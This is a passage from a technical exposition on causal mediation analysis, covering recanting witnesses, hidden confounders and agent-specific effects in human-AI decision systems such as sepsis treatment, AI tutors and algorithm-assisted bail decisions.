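- Among days with the same gate position and the same actual weather, the flood rate does not depend on the reading.

The first condition allows the analyst to take the gate probabilities from calm days, and the second to take the flood rates from stormy ones. If the weather itself is random, the prediction is

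$$E[Y_{r=x^*,\,w=x}] = \sum_d E[Y\mid x,d]\;P(d\mid x^*),$$

which is the mediation formula again, without any assumption that links two worlds. An experiment can also refute it. In the example with the maintenance crew, an engineer who sent calm readings during simulated storms would see floods in 69.5% of runs instead of the predicted 65%. The agent, believing the weather was calm, would open the gate only when the crew was there.

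The reply works only if the components are real, meaning that someone can set them separately. If two variables are both defined as equal to the weather and nobody can set them separately, the conditions hold trivially and no experiment can test them. Robins and colleagues show that one separate component is enough, so an engineer who controls the weather reading does not also need to control the rain. Nabi and Benkeser find such splits credible in carefully engineered settings, such as trials of vaccines in which some ingredients provoke immunity and others cause side effects, but more contentious elsewhere. AI agents are often well suited to such splits because an engineer can edit what a model reads without changing anything else.

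### A trial of an AI tutor

In some studies the AI is the cause and a human response is the mediator. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a tutoring system in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same lessons and the same AI chatbot. The trial randomised individual students to either practice problems chosen by a reinforcement learning algorithm, which adapted the difficulty to each student, or a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled.

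Students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.156 standard deviations higher (0.150 after adjustment for background) on a final written exam taken without devices. Chung and colleagues then asked how much of this gain came through engagement, which they measured by either total time on the platform or the number of problem attempts.

| Effect on exam score, in standard deviations | Through total time | Through number of attempts |
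|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect | 0.193 | 0.153 |
| Direct effect | −0.031 | 0.009 |
| Total effect | 0.162 | 0.162 |

Neither direct effect differs significantly from zero. A separate path analysis estimated the total effect at 0.158 and again attributed all of it to engagement. Students who make more attempts usually spend more time, so the two indirect effects overlap, and adding them would count some of the effect twice.

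Randomising the tutor makes the estimate of the total effect credible, but the researchers did not randomise engagement. Students decided how long to work, and a diligent student may work longer and score higher under any tutor. Chung and colleagues acknowledge this and do not interpret the mediation estimates as necessarily causal. They adjust for school, prior programming experience, academic performance and stated motivation. Motivation happened to differ between the groups, with 43.5% of students with the adaptive sequence saying they took the course to learn skills for the AI era, compared with 32.0% of the others.

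They also ran a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong unmeasured confounding would have to be to change the result. It measures confounding by $\rho$, the correlation between the parts of engagement and exam score that the statistical models leave unexplained. $\rho$ is zero when there is no unmeasured confounding, and the estimated indirect effect disappears for both measures of engagement when $\rho$ is about 0.3.

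Chung and colleagues regard this as robustness to moderate confounding, but a correlation of 0.3 is plausible. A single unmeasured trait, such as diligence, would produce it if the trait accounted for 30% of the unexplained variation in both engagement and exam scores. There would still be a total effect, but engagement would no longer explain it.

Students in the adaptive group also received harder problems on average, and harder problems could both take longer and teach more. Difficulty would then affect both engagement and exam score, and because the treatment itself changes difficulty, adjusting for it cannot remove the confounding. Chung and colleagues argue from an earlier pilot, in which difficulty was random, that difficulty does not explain the gain. But the pilot regression covers only 28 students, and its estimate of 0.417 standard deviations per level of difficulty (standard error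 0.358) is too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect. Splitting the cause into components would not help much either, because it is hard to see which component of a problem sequence could change students' effort without changing what they practise.

### Advice that reaches only the judge

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided some of these difficulties by closing the direct path. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studied an algorithm that scores the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime, and recommends either release on a signed promise or cash bail. Court staff gave the judge the scores and recommendation if the case number ended in an even digit. Of the 1,891 cases analysed, the judge decided 943 without the advice and 948 with it, and released 705 people on a signed promise in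 each group.

The arrested people did not know whether the judge had seen the advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) therefore assumes that the advice could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision. The direct effect is then zero, so the total effect of providing the advice equals the effect through the judge's decision. Randomisation identifies this effect without the mediation formula or any cross-world assumption. The assumption would fail if the judge told an arrested person about the recommendation and this changed that person's behaviour.

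The advice had a small effect on the judge's decisions. They differed from the algorithm's recommendations in 30.1% of cases without the advice and 24.5% with it, and the advice did not make them more accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the wider evidence in *Man and Machine* and conclude that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But a small average effect can hide responses in opposite directions. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the advice made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom the algorithm rated as risky.

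The trial did not randomise bail itself, so the effect of the judge's decision on later behaviour is harder to establish. The judge read a police affidavit in every case and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's job and family, but the researchers could see none of this information. It could influence both the decision and what the defendant did next, so Imai and colleagues included a sensitivity analysis for this part of their results.

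## The recanting witness: when one variable feeds two paths

The operator of the upstream reservoir may release water in response to a storm, and the release may affect both the gate agent and the flood. In that case, the storm's effect through the gate is undetermined, even if all the noise terms are independent.

The natural indirect effect requires the flood rate when the river gets calm weather but the agent acts as it would in a storm. The river must therefore receive $R_{x^*}$, the water that the operator would release in calm weather, while the agent must see $R_x$, the release that the operator would choose in a storm. Steen and Vansteelandt derive an expression for such cases:

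$$E[Y_{x^*,D_x}] = \sum_{r,\,r',\,d} E[Y\mid x^*,r,d]\;P(d\mid x,r')\;P(R_{x^*}=r,\;R_x=r').$$

We can get the flood rates and the gate probabilities from the record, but not the last factor. That factor is the probability that, on the same day, the operator would release $r$ in calm weather and $r'$ in a storm. Each day has only one kind of weather, so no record contains such pairs. The record shows how often the operator chooses each release in calm weather and in storms, but many sets of joint probabilities would fit those frequencies.

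### The criterion

Avin and colleagues identified the pattern in the causal graph that creates this problem. As before, the analyst chooses which arrows are active. A variable $R$, other than the cause $X$, is a recanting witness for the effect of $X$ on $Y$ if following the arrows gives

- an active path from $X$ to $R$,
- an active path from $R$ to $Y$, and
- another path from $R$ to $Y$ that contains at least one inactive arrow.

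The reservoir release meets all three conditions. The storm changes the release, the release affects the flood through the gate (active), and it also affects the flood directly by raising the river (inactive).

$R$ is called a recanting witness because it must take its storm value for one path and its calm value for the other, like a witness in court who gives one account and then changes it.

Avin and colleagues prove that if there is a recanting witness, the path-specific effect is not identifiable, even from the results of every possible experiment on the variables in the graph. They also prove that experiments determine the effect when there is no recanting witness and the noise terms are independent. A computer can check for a witness in time proportional to the size of the graph.

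Some papers use the term "recanting witness criterion" in opposite senses. Avin and colleagues say a graph "satisfies" the criterion when it contains a recanting witness, whereas *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) uses the term for the assumption that there is no recanting witness.

Steen and Vansteelandt look for witnesses only among the variables that the cause affects directly. This is enough because, if a witness lies further downstream, the first variable on the active path to it is also a witness.

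When there is no witness, the calculation resembles the one for the total effect, except that each variable uses either the new or the reference value of the cause, depending on whether the arrow from the cause to that variable is active. Take the narrower question from earlier, about the agent's own reaction to the storm without any change that comes from the operator. The arrow from weather to release is now inactive, so the release has its calm value everywhere:

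$$E[Y_{x^*,\,R_{x^*},\,D_{x,R_{x^*}}}] = \sum_{r,\,d} E[Y\mid x^*,r,d]\;P(d\mid x,r)\;P(r\mid x^*).$$

This formula needs only one release per day, so the record can supply every factor.

The storm can reach the flood by four paths: directly, through the gate alone, through the release alone, or through the release and then the gate. In a graph of this shape, *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) finds that only the effects of the two paths through the release, the recanting witness, are generally not identifiable, though their sum is. The town can learn how much the operator's reaction matters overall, but not how much of that comes from the released water itself and how much from the agent's response to the release.

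### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Avin and colleagues proved that a recanting witness makes the effect unidentifiable by constructing two models that predict the same results for every experiment but give different values for the effect. The models are abstract, but they fit a simple software example.

An agent copies a setting from a configuration file to the servers it manages, and a payment service reads the same file directly. A maintenance script may edit the file first. Let $X$ be 1 if the script runs and $R$ be 1 if the file then contains an error. The agent copies any error it finds, so its action is $D = R$. An outage ($Y = 1$) occurs if the file contains an error, the agent copies one, or there is an unrelated fault, which has probability 1/2.

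To measure how much of the script's effect on outages runs through the agent, we must have the agent read the file as it would be with the script, and the payment service read the file as it would be without the script.

The noise term for the file has three equally likely values. In the flipping model, the script always removes an error if the file has one and introduces one if it doesn't. In the repairing model, the script sometimes removes an error and never introduces one.

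| Noise value | Flipping model, no script | Flipping model, script | Repairing model, no script | Repairing model, script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No error | Error | Error | Error |
| 2 | Error | No error | Error | No error |
| 3 | Error | No error | No error | No error |

In both models, the file contains an error in two-thirds of cases without the script and one-third of cases with it. Running the script lowers the probability of an outage from 5/6 to 2/3. An experimenter could also edit the file by hand or override the agent, with or without running the script. Editing the file by hand makes the script irrelevant, and everything downstream of the file works identically in both models. Every experiment therefore gives the same results in both models.

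Now consider the mixed scenario. In the flipping model, exactly one of the two versions of the file contains an error, whatever the noise value. Either the payment service or the agent reads that version, so an outage is certain. In the repairing model, noise values 1 and 2 lead to an outage because the payment service reads a faulty file. With noise value 3 neither version has an error, so an outage occurs only if there is an unrelated fault. The probability is

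$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{6}.$$

Without the script, the probability of an outage is also 5/6. The effect through the agent is therefore 1 − 5/6 = 1/6 in the flipping model and zero in the repairing model. In the flipping model, the path through the agent makes outages more likely even though the script makes them less likely overall. Any other pairing that fits the experiments gives an effect between these two values.

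Reading the script's code may rule out the flipping model. A test environment that can rerun the same case with and without the script, under the same noise, would also settle the question. Ordinary experiments can't, because they observe each case under only one condition.

Avin and colleagues prove the result for larger graphs by reducing them to this one. If the effect were identifiable in a larger graph with a witness, it would also be identifiable in the small graph, which the two models rule out. Adding arrows or hidden common causes to a graph never makes an unidentifiable effect identifiable.

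### Moving the inactive arrows

Avin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with AZT, a drug for AIDS patients. In their graph, AZT can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, while headaches affect it only through painkillers.

A researcher who suspects that AZT interacts badly with antibiotics might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients used antibiotics as they would without AZT. Answering this means deactivating the arrow from antibiotics to survival. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because it affects survival directly and also affects whether patients take antibiotics. The same patient would need to have the pneumonia that AZT causes for the first path and not have it for the second, so no experiment can determine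 the effect.

The same question about painkillers does have an answer. Deactivating the arrow from painkillers to survival creates no witness, because headaches have no other route to survival. If $S$ is survival, $H$ is headaches, and $a$ and $a^*$ mean with and without AZT, then

$$P(S=s \text{ in the mixed scenario}) = \sum_h P(S_{a,h}=s)\;P(H_{a^*}=h).$$

One experiment could measure how often patients have headaches without AZT. Another could measure survival with AZT when the experimenter also controls whether patients have headaches.

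Two rules explain why the drugs differ. Neither rule changes the value of the effect:

- If every arrow out of a variable is inactive, reactivate those arrows and deactivate the arrows into the variable instead.
- If every path from the cause through an inactive arrow already contains another inactive arrow further upstream, reactivate the downstream one.

For painkillers, the first rule moves the inactive arrow back to the arrow from headaches to painkillers, then to the arrow from AZT to headaches. For antibiotics, it moves the inactive arrow back to the arrow from pneumonia to antibiotics. The rule can't move it any further because pneumonia also has an active arrow to survival.

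Once neither rule applies, the remaining inactive arrows all start at the cause if there is no witness. Otherwise, at least one witness has both active and inactive arrows leaving it. So in a model with independent noise, every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to the effect of sending the new value of the cause along some of its outgoing arrows and the reference value along the others. The engineer who sends the floodgate agent a calm reading during a storm does this. With a witness, the analyst would have to send both values along the same arrow.

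### Why recording another variable seems to destroy an answer

Under this criterion, more information can appear to make the question harder. Suppose the analyst of the outages has no record of the configuration file. The graph then has arrows from the script to the agent, from the script to the outage, and from the agent to the outage. It contains no witness, and the mediation formula gives a number. If a colleague then finds a log of the file's contents and adds the file to the graph, the effect becomes unidentifiable.

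But the number was wrong. Without the script, outages occur in every case in which the agent copied an error and in half of the others. With the script, the agent copies an error one-third of the time. The formula combines these figures to give

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

so it puts the effect through the agent at 2/3 − 5/6 = −1/6. The true effect is zero in the repairing model and +1/6 in the flipping model, so the formula is wrong in both.

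Randomising the agent's action would not fix this. Without the script, an outage is certain if the experimenter makes the agent copy an error, and has probability 5/6 if the experimenter prevents the copying. The formula then gives 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 5/6 = 8/9, which is still wrong in both models. It would be correct only if the file's state with the script were independent of its state without it.

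The theorem that guarantees identification when there is no recanting witness also requires independent noise terms. Leaving the file out of the model violates this condition, because the file's noise becomes part of the noise for both the agent's action and the outage. Recording the file only reveals the problem, since, as Andrews and Didelez point out, a variable in this position prevents identification whether or not anyone observes it.

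Adjusting for the file, as one would for an ordinary common cause, doesn't help either. It compares only cases where the file is in the same state. The agent in this example responds to the script only through the file, so the adjusted effect through the agent would always be zero.

Every causal graph leaves something out, so an analyst can't rule out recanting witnesses by looking at the graph alone. In Andrews and Didelez's knee replacement example, the arrow from surgery to quality of life includes the effect of scarring. If scars don't affect walking speed, scarring isn't a recanting witness, although the hidden genetic marker still makes the natural effects unidentifiable. A researcher who thinks scars also slow people down would have to add scarring to the graph, where it would be a recanting witness for the effect through walking speed. Whether a recanting witness exists can depend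 on a single arrow, and researchers may disagree about including it.

### Hidden common causes

A hidden common cause can create the same conflict between two different variables. Ilya Shpitser extended the criterion to these cases in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*.

To apply the extended criterion, we draw a double-headed arrow between any two recorded variables that share a hidden cause. We then remove the cause under study and keep only the outcome and the variables that still affect it. A group of variables linked by double-headed arrows is a district, and a variable with no such arrows is a district of its own. A district is recanting if the cause has both an active path and a path that is not fully active to the outcome, and each begins with an arrow into that district. If both arrows point to the same variable, that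 variable is a recanting witness.

Shpitser proves that experiments determine a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting district. Without one, observational data determine the effect if and only if they determine the total effect.

In the earlier river gauge example, the river's level affects both the gate and the flood but is not recorded, so the gate and the flood form one district. The storm has an active arrow to the gate and an inactive arrow to the flood, so the district is recanting. Randomising the gate would show how its position affects flooding, but not how much of the storm's effect runs through the agent. That amount would still depend on how the agent's choice in calm weather relates to the river level on the same day.

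A hidden common cause does not prevent identification if the treatment's arrows into the variables that share it are all active or all inactive. Shpitser describes HIV patients who receive a drug over two months. Side effects can lead patients to skip doses, and unmeasured general health influences both side effects and survival. A researcher wants to measure the drug's effect on survival through adherence, excluding changes in adherence caused by side effects. Side effects in both months form a district with survival, and adherence in each month is a separate district. The drug's arrows into the first district are all inactive and its arrows into the other two are all active, so the effect is identifiable. If a hidden factor also linked adherence in the second month to side effects or survival, the two districts would merge into a recanting district.

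A single recanting district makes the whole effect unidentifiable, even if it involves only one of several doses. *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (2019) extends the criterion to effects within a subgroup, such as patients with a particular symptom.

### The linear exception

Avin and colleagues note that path-specific effects can be identifiable in linear models even when there is a recanting witness. This is because the average of a sum depends only on the average of each part, so it doesn't matter how the witness's two values are paired.

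Suppose we measure the cost of errors instead of whether there is an outage. An error in the file costs 10 units through the payment service, and an error that the agent copies costs another 6:

$$\text{cost} = 10R + 6D.$$

With the script, the agent copies an error in one-third of cases instead of two-thirds. The script's average effect on cost through the agent is therefore 6 × (1/3 − 2/3) = −2 in both the flipping and the repairing model.

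In this example, it is enough that the two costs add up. They would not if one error made the other irrelevant. For instance, if a faulty file has already caused an outage, an error that the agent copies makes no difference. The same is true of many harms that either happen or don't, such as a flood or a death, so an analyst who assumes linearity needs a reason to think the harms through the two paths are additive.

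Even in a linear model, not every regression coefficient has a causal interpretation. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) proposes a separate test for whether one does. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) defines the path-specific effect differently, so that data can determine it even with a recanting witness.

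### Witnesses in AI systems

In software, the recanting witness is often a shared file. Agents often work in the same folders and databases as other programs, so a change to a file can affect an outcome both through the agent and independently of it. But the same file may be a recanting witness for one question and not for another. If we ask how much of the maintenance script's effect runs through the file, the paths through the agent and the payment service are both active, so there is no conflict. Counting the payment service as part of the agent would also remove the conflict.

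An agent's memory can also be a recanting witness. Suppose a shopping assistant stores a note about each customer's tastes, and the shop changes the questions the note is based on. The shop wants to know how much this change affects sales through the assistant's recommendations. The note is a witness if a marketing program also uses it to choose which emails to send. Even without the marketing program, the note is a witness if the assistant also uses it to decide on discounts and the shop wants to exclude their effect. It isn't a witness if it affects sales only through the recommendations.

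The witness may also be a person's state of mind. Suppose a chatbot's unhelpful first answer annoys a user. The user's mood changes their next message, which changes the chatbot's later answers. The mood also makes the user more likely to cancel a subscription, whatever those answers are. If we ask how much of the first answer's effect on cancellations runs through the later answers, the user's mood is a recanting witness. A transcript doesn't record the mood, so a graph built only from the transcript would not show the witness. Asking users to rate their mood after each answer would reveal it, but would not make the effect identifiable.

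When agents act repeatedly, the state of the environment after one action usually affects both the next action and later states. Triantafyllou and colleagues use the recanting witness criterion to prove that the effect of an action through other agents' later actions is not identifiable.

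## Agents that act and respond over many steps

When an AI system helps treat a patient over several days, measuring how much of one recommendation's effect runs through the clinician requires a causal model of the whole course of treatment.

### Agents and environment in one model

The usual starting point is a multi-agent Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and a probability for each next state given the current state and everyone's actions. Each agent's policy gives the probability of each of its actions in each state. "Markov" means that the past affects what happens next only through the current state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a single run.

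Triantafyllou and colleagues turn this process into a structural causal model by giving every state and every action a function and a noise term:

$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_{1,t}, \dots, A_{n,t}, U_{S,t+1}), \qquad A_{i,t} = \pi_i(S_t, U_{i,t}).$$

Here $S_t$ is the state at step $t$, $A_{i,t}$ is the action of agent $i$ and $\pi_i$ is its policy. The outcome $Y$ is a later state, or a feature of one, such as whether the patient is alive. The noise terms are independent of one another. The functions must reproduce the process, so the share of noise values that take a patient from one state to another under a given treatment must equal the probability of that transition. Many sets of functions meet this condition, and they can differ in what they imply would have happened to a particular patient.

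The model also covers agents that take turns. In the sepsis case, the clinician's turn is a separate step, and the state the clinician sees is the patient's condition together with the AI's recommendation.

Independent noise is a strong assumption when one of the agents is a clinician, who may notice things about the patient that the model's states omit. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave such hidden common causes to future work.

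Delayed effects can matter more than immediate ones. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis* (2023) also models mediation as a Markov decision process, in which a mediator affects both current and later outcomes. In its case study, using data from the Intern Health Study, delayed effects dominated the average effect of the treatment.

### The state as a recanting witness

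Over two steps, an action $A_0$ affects the state $S_1$, which affects $S_2$ both directly and through the agents' next actions. A patient's condition in the morning, for example, directly affects their condition in the evening.

Suppose we want to know how much of the effect of $A_0$ on $S_2$ runs through the clinician's next action. The clinician must respond to the value $S_1$ would have under the new $A_0$, while the patient's illness continues from the value $S_1$ had under the original $A_0$. $S_1$ would need two values at once, so it is a recanting witness.

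For example, suppose blood pressure falls in half of all patients after treatment C and in half after treatment E. Patients need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, if and only if their blood pressure falls. The clinician gives vasopressors to exactly those patients, so everyone survives. Now suppose every patient receives C but the clinician acts as they would have acted after E. If C and E lower blood pressure in the same patients, the clinician still treats the right ones and nobody dies. If E lowers it only in the patients whom C spares, the clinician gives vasopressors to exactly the patients who don't need them, and the other half die. The effect through the clinician is zero in the first case and −0.5 in the second, but every trial would give the same results in both.

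Triantafyllou and colleagues prove more generally that the effect of an action through any chosen set of agents is not identifiable if the outcome lies more than one step after the action. For an outcome two steps ahead, the proof uses the witness just described. Later outcomes depend on the state at that step, so the effects on them are not identifiable either. If the outcome is only one step ahead, no agent acts in between, so the effect through later actions is zero.

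The chosen set can be all the agents, or only the agent whose action we are studying. So the theorem also applies to an AI agent working alone, if we ask how much of one action's effect runs through the agent's own later choices.

The theorem is about what the graph and the data can establish in general, but particular environments can be easier. If the next state depends only on the latest actions, the current state has no second route to the outcome and is not a witness. If we know exactly how each action changes the state, we know both values required for the witness. The sepsis case with a single recommendation did not raise the problem because only the recommendation itself changes between the recommendation and the clinician's decision, and we know both versions of it.

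### Why path-specific effects can mislead

Even with a fully known model, we have to choose which quantity to calculate. An ordinary path-specific effect can give misleading answers when agents act repeatedly.

Suppose treatment takes two rounds. The AI recommended C in both, the clinician accepted both times, and the patient died. After C, the patient's blood pressure held steady until it was too late to help. If the AI had recommended E in the first round, blood pressure would have fallen visibly by the second, and the AI would then have recommended vasopressors. Assume the model gives this patient the following chances of survival.

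| First treatment | C in round two | Vasopressors in round two |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0.6 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.9 |

We want to know how much of the effect of recommending E runs through the clinician. We hold the AI's second recommendation at C because its later reaction should not count. We also deactivate the arrow that carries the first recommendation to the patient, so the patient still receives C unless the clinician intervenes.

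Suppose a clinician ignores the AI's recommendations but takes over and orders vasopressors whenever blood pressure falls. With the arrow deactivated, blood pressure hasn't fallen by the second round, so the clinician does nothing and the path-specific effect is zero. But if the AI had actually recommended E, the clinician would have stepped in. Triantafyllou and colleagues consider the zero a problem because deactivating the arrow also blocks the clinician's response to the patient's changed condition.

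Reactivating the arrow creates the opposite problem. Suppose a clinician accepts every AI recommendation in every scenario. The patient now receives E in the first round and C in the second, and survives with probability 0.3. The path-specific effect is therefore 0.3 because of what E does to the patient, even though the clinician never overrides the AI.

### Three worlds

To avoid both problems, Triantafyllou and colleagues define the agent-specific effect, the effect of one action on the outcome that travels through the later actions of a chosen set of agents. The definition uses three worlds with the same noise:

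- In the first world, the agent takes the new action, and all agents then respond according to their policies.
- In the second world, the agent takes the original action, and again all agents respond.
- In the third world, the agent takes the original action, but we copy the later actions of the chosen agents from the first world and those of all other agents from the second.

The agent-specific effect is the difference in the outcome between the third world and the second. If $a$ is the new action, $a^*$ the original one and $N$ the chosen set of agents,

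$$ASE^{N}_{a,a^*} = P\big(Y_{a^*,\,N(a),\,\bar N(a^*)}=y\big) - P\big(Y_{a^*}=y\big),$$

where $N(a)$ stands for the later actions that the chosen agents would take after $a$, and $\bar N(a^*)$ for the later actions that the others would take after $a^*$. When we analyse a past case, the second world is simply what happened, and we compute the other two with noise values that fit the record.

In the example, the third world always begins with C. The clinician who takes over when blood pressure falls would have ordered vasopressors after E, so we copy that order. The patient receives C and then vasopressors, and survives with probability 0.6. The clinician who never overrides would also have accepted both recommendations after E, so the patient receives C twice and dies.

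| Effect of recommending E on survival | Clinician takes over when blood pressure falls | Clinician never overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Path-specific effect, arrow to patient deactivated | 0 | 0 |
| Path-specific effect, arrow to patient active | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Agent-specific effect through the clinician | 0.6 | 0 |

Only the last row shows a positive effect for the clinician who responds and no effect for the clinician who doesn't. It also leaves out the further 0.3 that the responding clinician's patient gains from receiving E instead of C before the vasopressors.

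The agent-specific effect also includes reactions to reactions. Suppose that, after E, the AI would have recommended ending treatment in the second round, and that this would have alarmed the clinician into ordering vasopressors. Both path-specific effects hold the AI's second recommendation at C, so they exclude this reaction. The agent-specific effect includes it because it takes the clinician's order from the first world, where the AI responds freely.

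The third world is only a way to isolate one route, like the mixed scenarios used to define natural effects, so it can look strange. In the example, a clinician orders vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure has not fallen, which this clinician would never do.

In practice, the result also depends on how the model describes an action. The clinician who never overrides has a score of zero because the model records the action as "accept", and accepting in the third world means giving C. Suppose the AI's first-round order takes effect without a signature, and the model instead records the treatment that the clinician signs for in the second round. After E, this clinician would have signed for vasopressors, and copying that signature into the third world gives an effect of 0.6. Recording "accept" suits a clinician who intervenes only in exceptional cases, while recording the treatment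 suits one who has to write every prescription. An analyst should choose between these descriptions before calculating the effect, because the same hospital records could support either.

An agent can also respond to a change without carrying any of its effect. In their later paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues tested a small grid world in which a language model tells two other agents which objects to collect and where to deliver them. They forced one of the two agents to pick up a green object instead of a pink one. The language model responded by sending that agent to a different delivery point, but none of the effect on the total reward ran through the language model's actions alone, because its instructions cannot change the environment directly. The other collecting agent did not respond. All of the effect that ran through later actions ran through the movements of the agent that had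 picked up the green object.

### Adding a third kind of arrow

In an ordinary path-specific effect, neither the active nor the inactive arrows can transmit what the clinician would have done in an undisturbed world where the AI had recommended E.

Triantafyllou and colleagues add such an arrow in what they call a fixed path-specific effect. They choose two sets of arrows with none in common, $g$ and $g^*$. Arrows in $g$ carry values from the world with the new action $x$, and arrows in $g^*$ carry values from the world with the original action $x^*$. The remaining arrows, $q$, work as usual. Each function becomes

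$$f_i^{\,q}(pa_i(q), u) = f_i\big(pa_i(q),\; pa_i(g)_{x},\; pa_i(g^*)_{x^*},\; u\big),$$

and the cause itself keeps its original value. The fixed path-specific effect is the resulting probability of the outcome minus its probability in the unmodified model under the original action.

To get the agent-specific effect, we put every arrow that leaves a later action of a chosen agent into $g$, and every arrow that leaves a later action of another agent into $g^*$. The patient's condition then develops from the original treatment, but the clinician's orders come from the world with E. The new definition also covers ordinary path-specific effects if we leave $g^*$ empty, put the inactive arrows into $g$, swap the new and original values, and add the total effect.

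### A simulated intensive care unit

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the measure in a simulation of sepsis treatment, adapted from the one in Oberst and Sontag's *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). The patient's state consists of heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation, glucose level and whether the patient has diabetes. In each round, the AI recommends one of the eight possible combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. The clinician either accepts the recommendation or substitutes another combination. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

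The researchers trained both policies in the simulator, but gave the AI slightly wrong information that made antibiotics seem more effective than they were and vasopressors less effective. As a result, the AI recommended antibiotics more often and vasopressors less often than the clinician would have. In 1,000 simulated cases, the two policies had similar rates of bad outcomes, but the clinician's patients tended to leave hospital sooner. A separate setting, the trust level, determined how often the clinician overrode the AI, and at full trust the clinician never overrode it.

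For each trust level, the researchers generated 100 cases in which treatment failed. For every alternative action that either agent could have taken, they estimated the chance that it would have saved the patient. Across both agents and all trust levels, 9,197 alternatives had a chance of at least 0.8, and the researchers kept these. For each one, they used 100 simulated counterfactual runs to calculate how much of the effect ran through the other agent. To make this effect identifiable, they assumed noise monotonicity, which restricts how noise can affect each variable.

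At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions with a total effect above 0.8 also had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In these cases, the clinician's changed behaviour would have saved most of the patients even if the AI's own actions had stayed the same.

The 40% is a share of unusually decisive alternatives in failed cases, so it does not describe the AI's recommendations in general. A high clinician-specific effect also doesn't rule out a large effect through the AI. In the two-round example, the effect through the clinician who takes over is 0.6, and the effect through the AI's second recommendation is also 0.6, because either agent could have provided the vasopressors. These add up to 1.2, which exceeds the total effect of 0.9, so dividing the total effect between the agents requires a further rule.

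As trust increased, the average clinician-specific effect of the AI's actions fell, reaching zero at full trust, while the effect of the clinician's actions through the AI rose. The path-specific effect through the clinician showed a weaker pattern and stayed positive even when the clinician accepted everything, as in the example above. The path-specific effect through the AI was counterintuitive at zero trust.

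The clinician-specific effect is zero at full trust by definition, because a clinician who always accepts the AI's advice takes the same action in all three worlds. That zero confirms that the measure behaves as intended, but it is not evidence about clinicians. The steady trend between the extremes is more informative. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that one could therefore use the measure to infer from past cases how much a clinician trusts an AI. But trust was the only clinician trait that varied in the simulation. In a real hospital, a low clinician-specific effect could also mean that the clinician was short of time or that the AI's advice was usually good.

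The researchers did not know the simulator's true causal model, so they repeated the analysis under five other versions of the monotonicity assumption and reached similar conclusions. In a later study, they found the same trend in 600 failed cases and 8,728 alternative actions, using a method that gives each agent a share of the effect.

### How real doctors respond to advice

The simulated clinician is equally likely to override the AI in every state, so it is no more likely to override a dangerous recommendation than a sensible one. Real doctors are more selective. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward were shown invented AI recommendations. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

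This difference matters for the agent-specific effect. In the original sepsis example, the clinician overrode a recommendation because it was odd. The simulated clinician cannot do this, so the clinician-specific effects in the study probably arise mostly because a different treatment changes the patient's later condition and the clinician responds to that change. With real doctors, the effect through the clinician could be larger for bad recommendations and smaller for good ones, which a single trust level would not capture.

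Doctors also do more than accept or replace advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians difficult written cases in an experiment and arranged the possible treatments on a grid of fluids and vasopressors. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% among physicians without advice. When the advice was poor, they chose a neighbouring treatment on the grid in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without advice, although this difference was not statistically significant. When the advice was good, they chose neighbouring treatments much less often than physicians without advice.

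These adjustments seem to have helped. Physicians who received a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, but they would have done so 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, which was not significantly different from 56.3%. A few participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, which is an effect through the clinician even when the final treatment is nothing like the recommendation.

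Such adjustments make the third world harder to define. Suppose a doctor would respond to E by ordering E with slightly more fluid. In the third world, where the AI recommends C, we could either copy the doctor's complete order or add the same amount of extra fluid to C. This choice doesn't arise in the simulation because its clinician only accepts or replaces the AI's recommendation.

Neither experiment followed doctors through repeated decisions about the same patient. Festor and colleagues explain that several decision points per patient would have made the number of scenarios grow exponentially, leaving fewer similar situations to compare. They also began every session with a safe recommendation to establish some trust in the system. If one bad recommendation makes a doctor more sceptical of the next, the doctor's policy changes during treatment. A model with fixed policies can represent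 this change only if its state includes the doctor's past experience with the AI, which hospital records rarely contain.

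## Obtaining an estimate when there is a recanting witness

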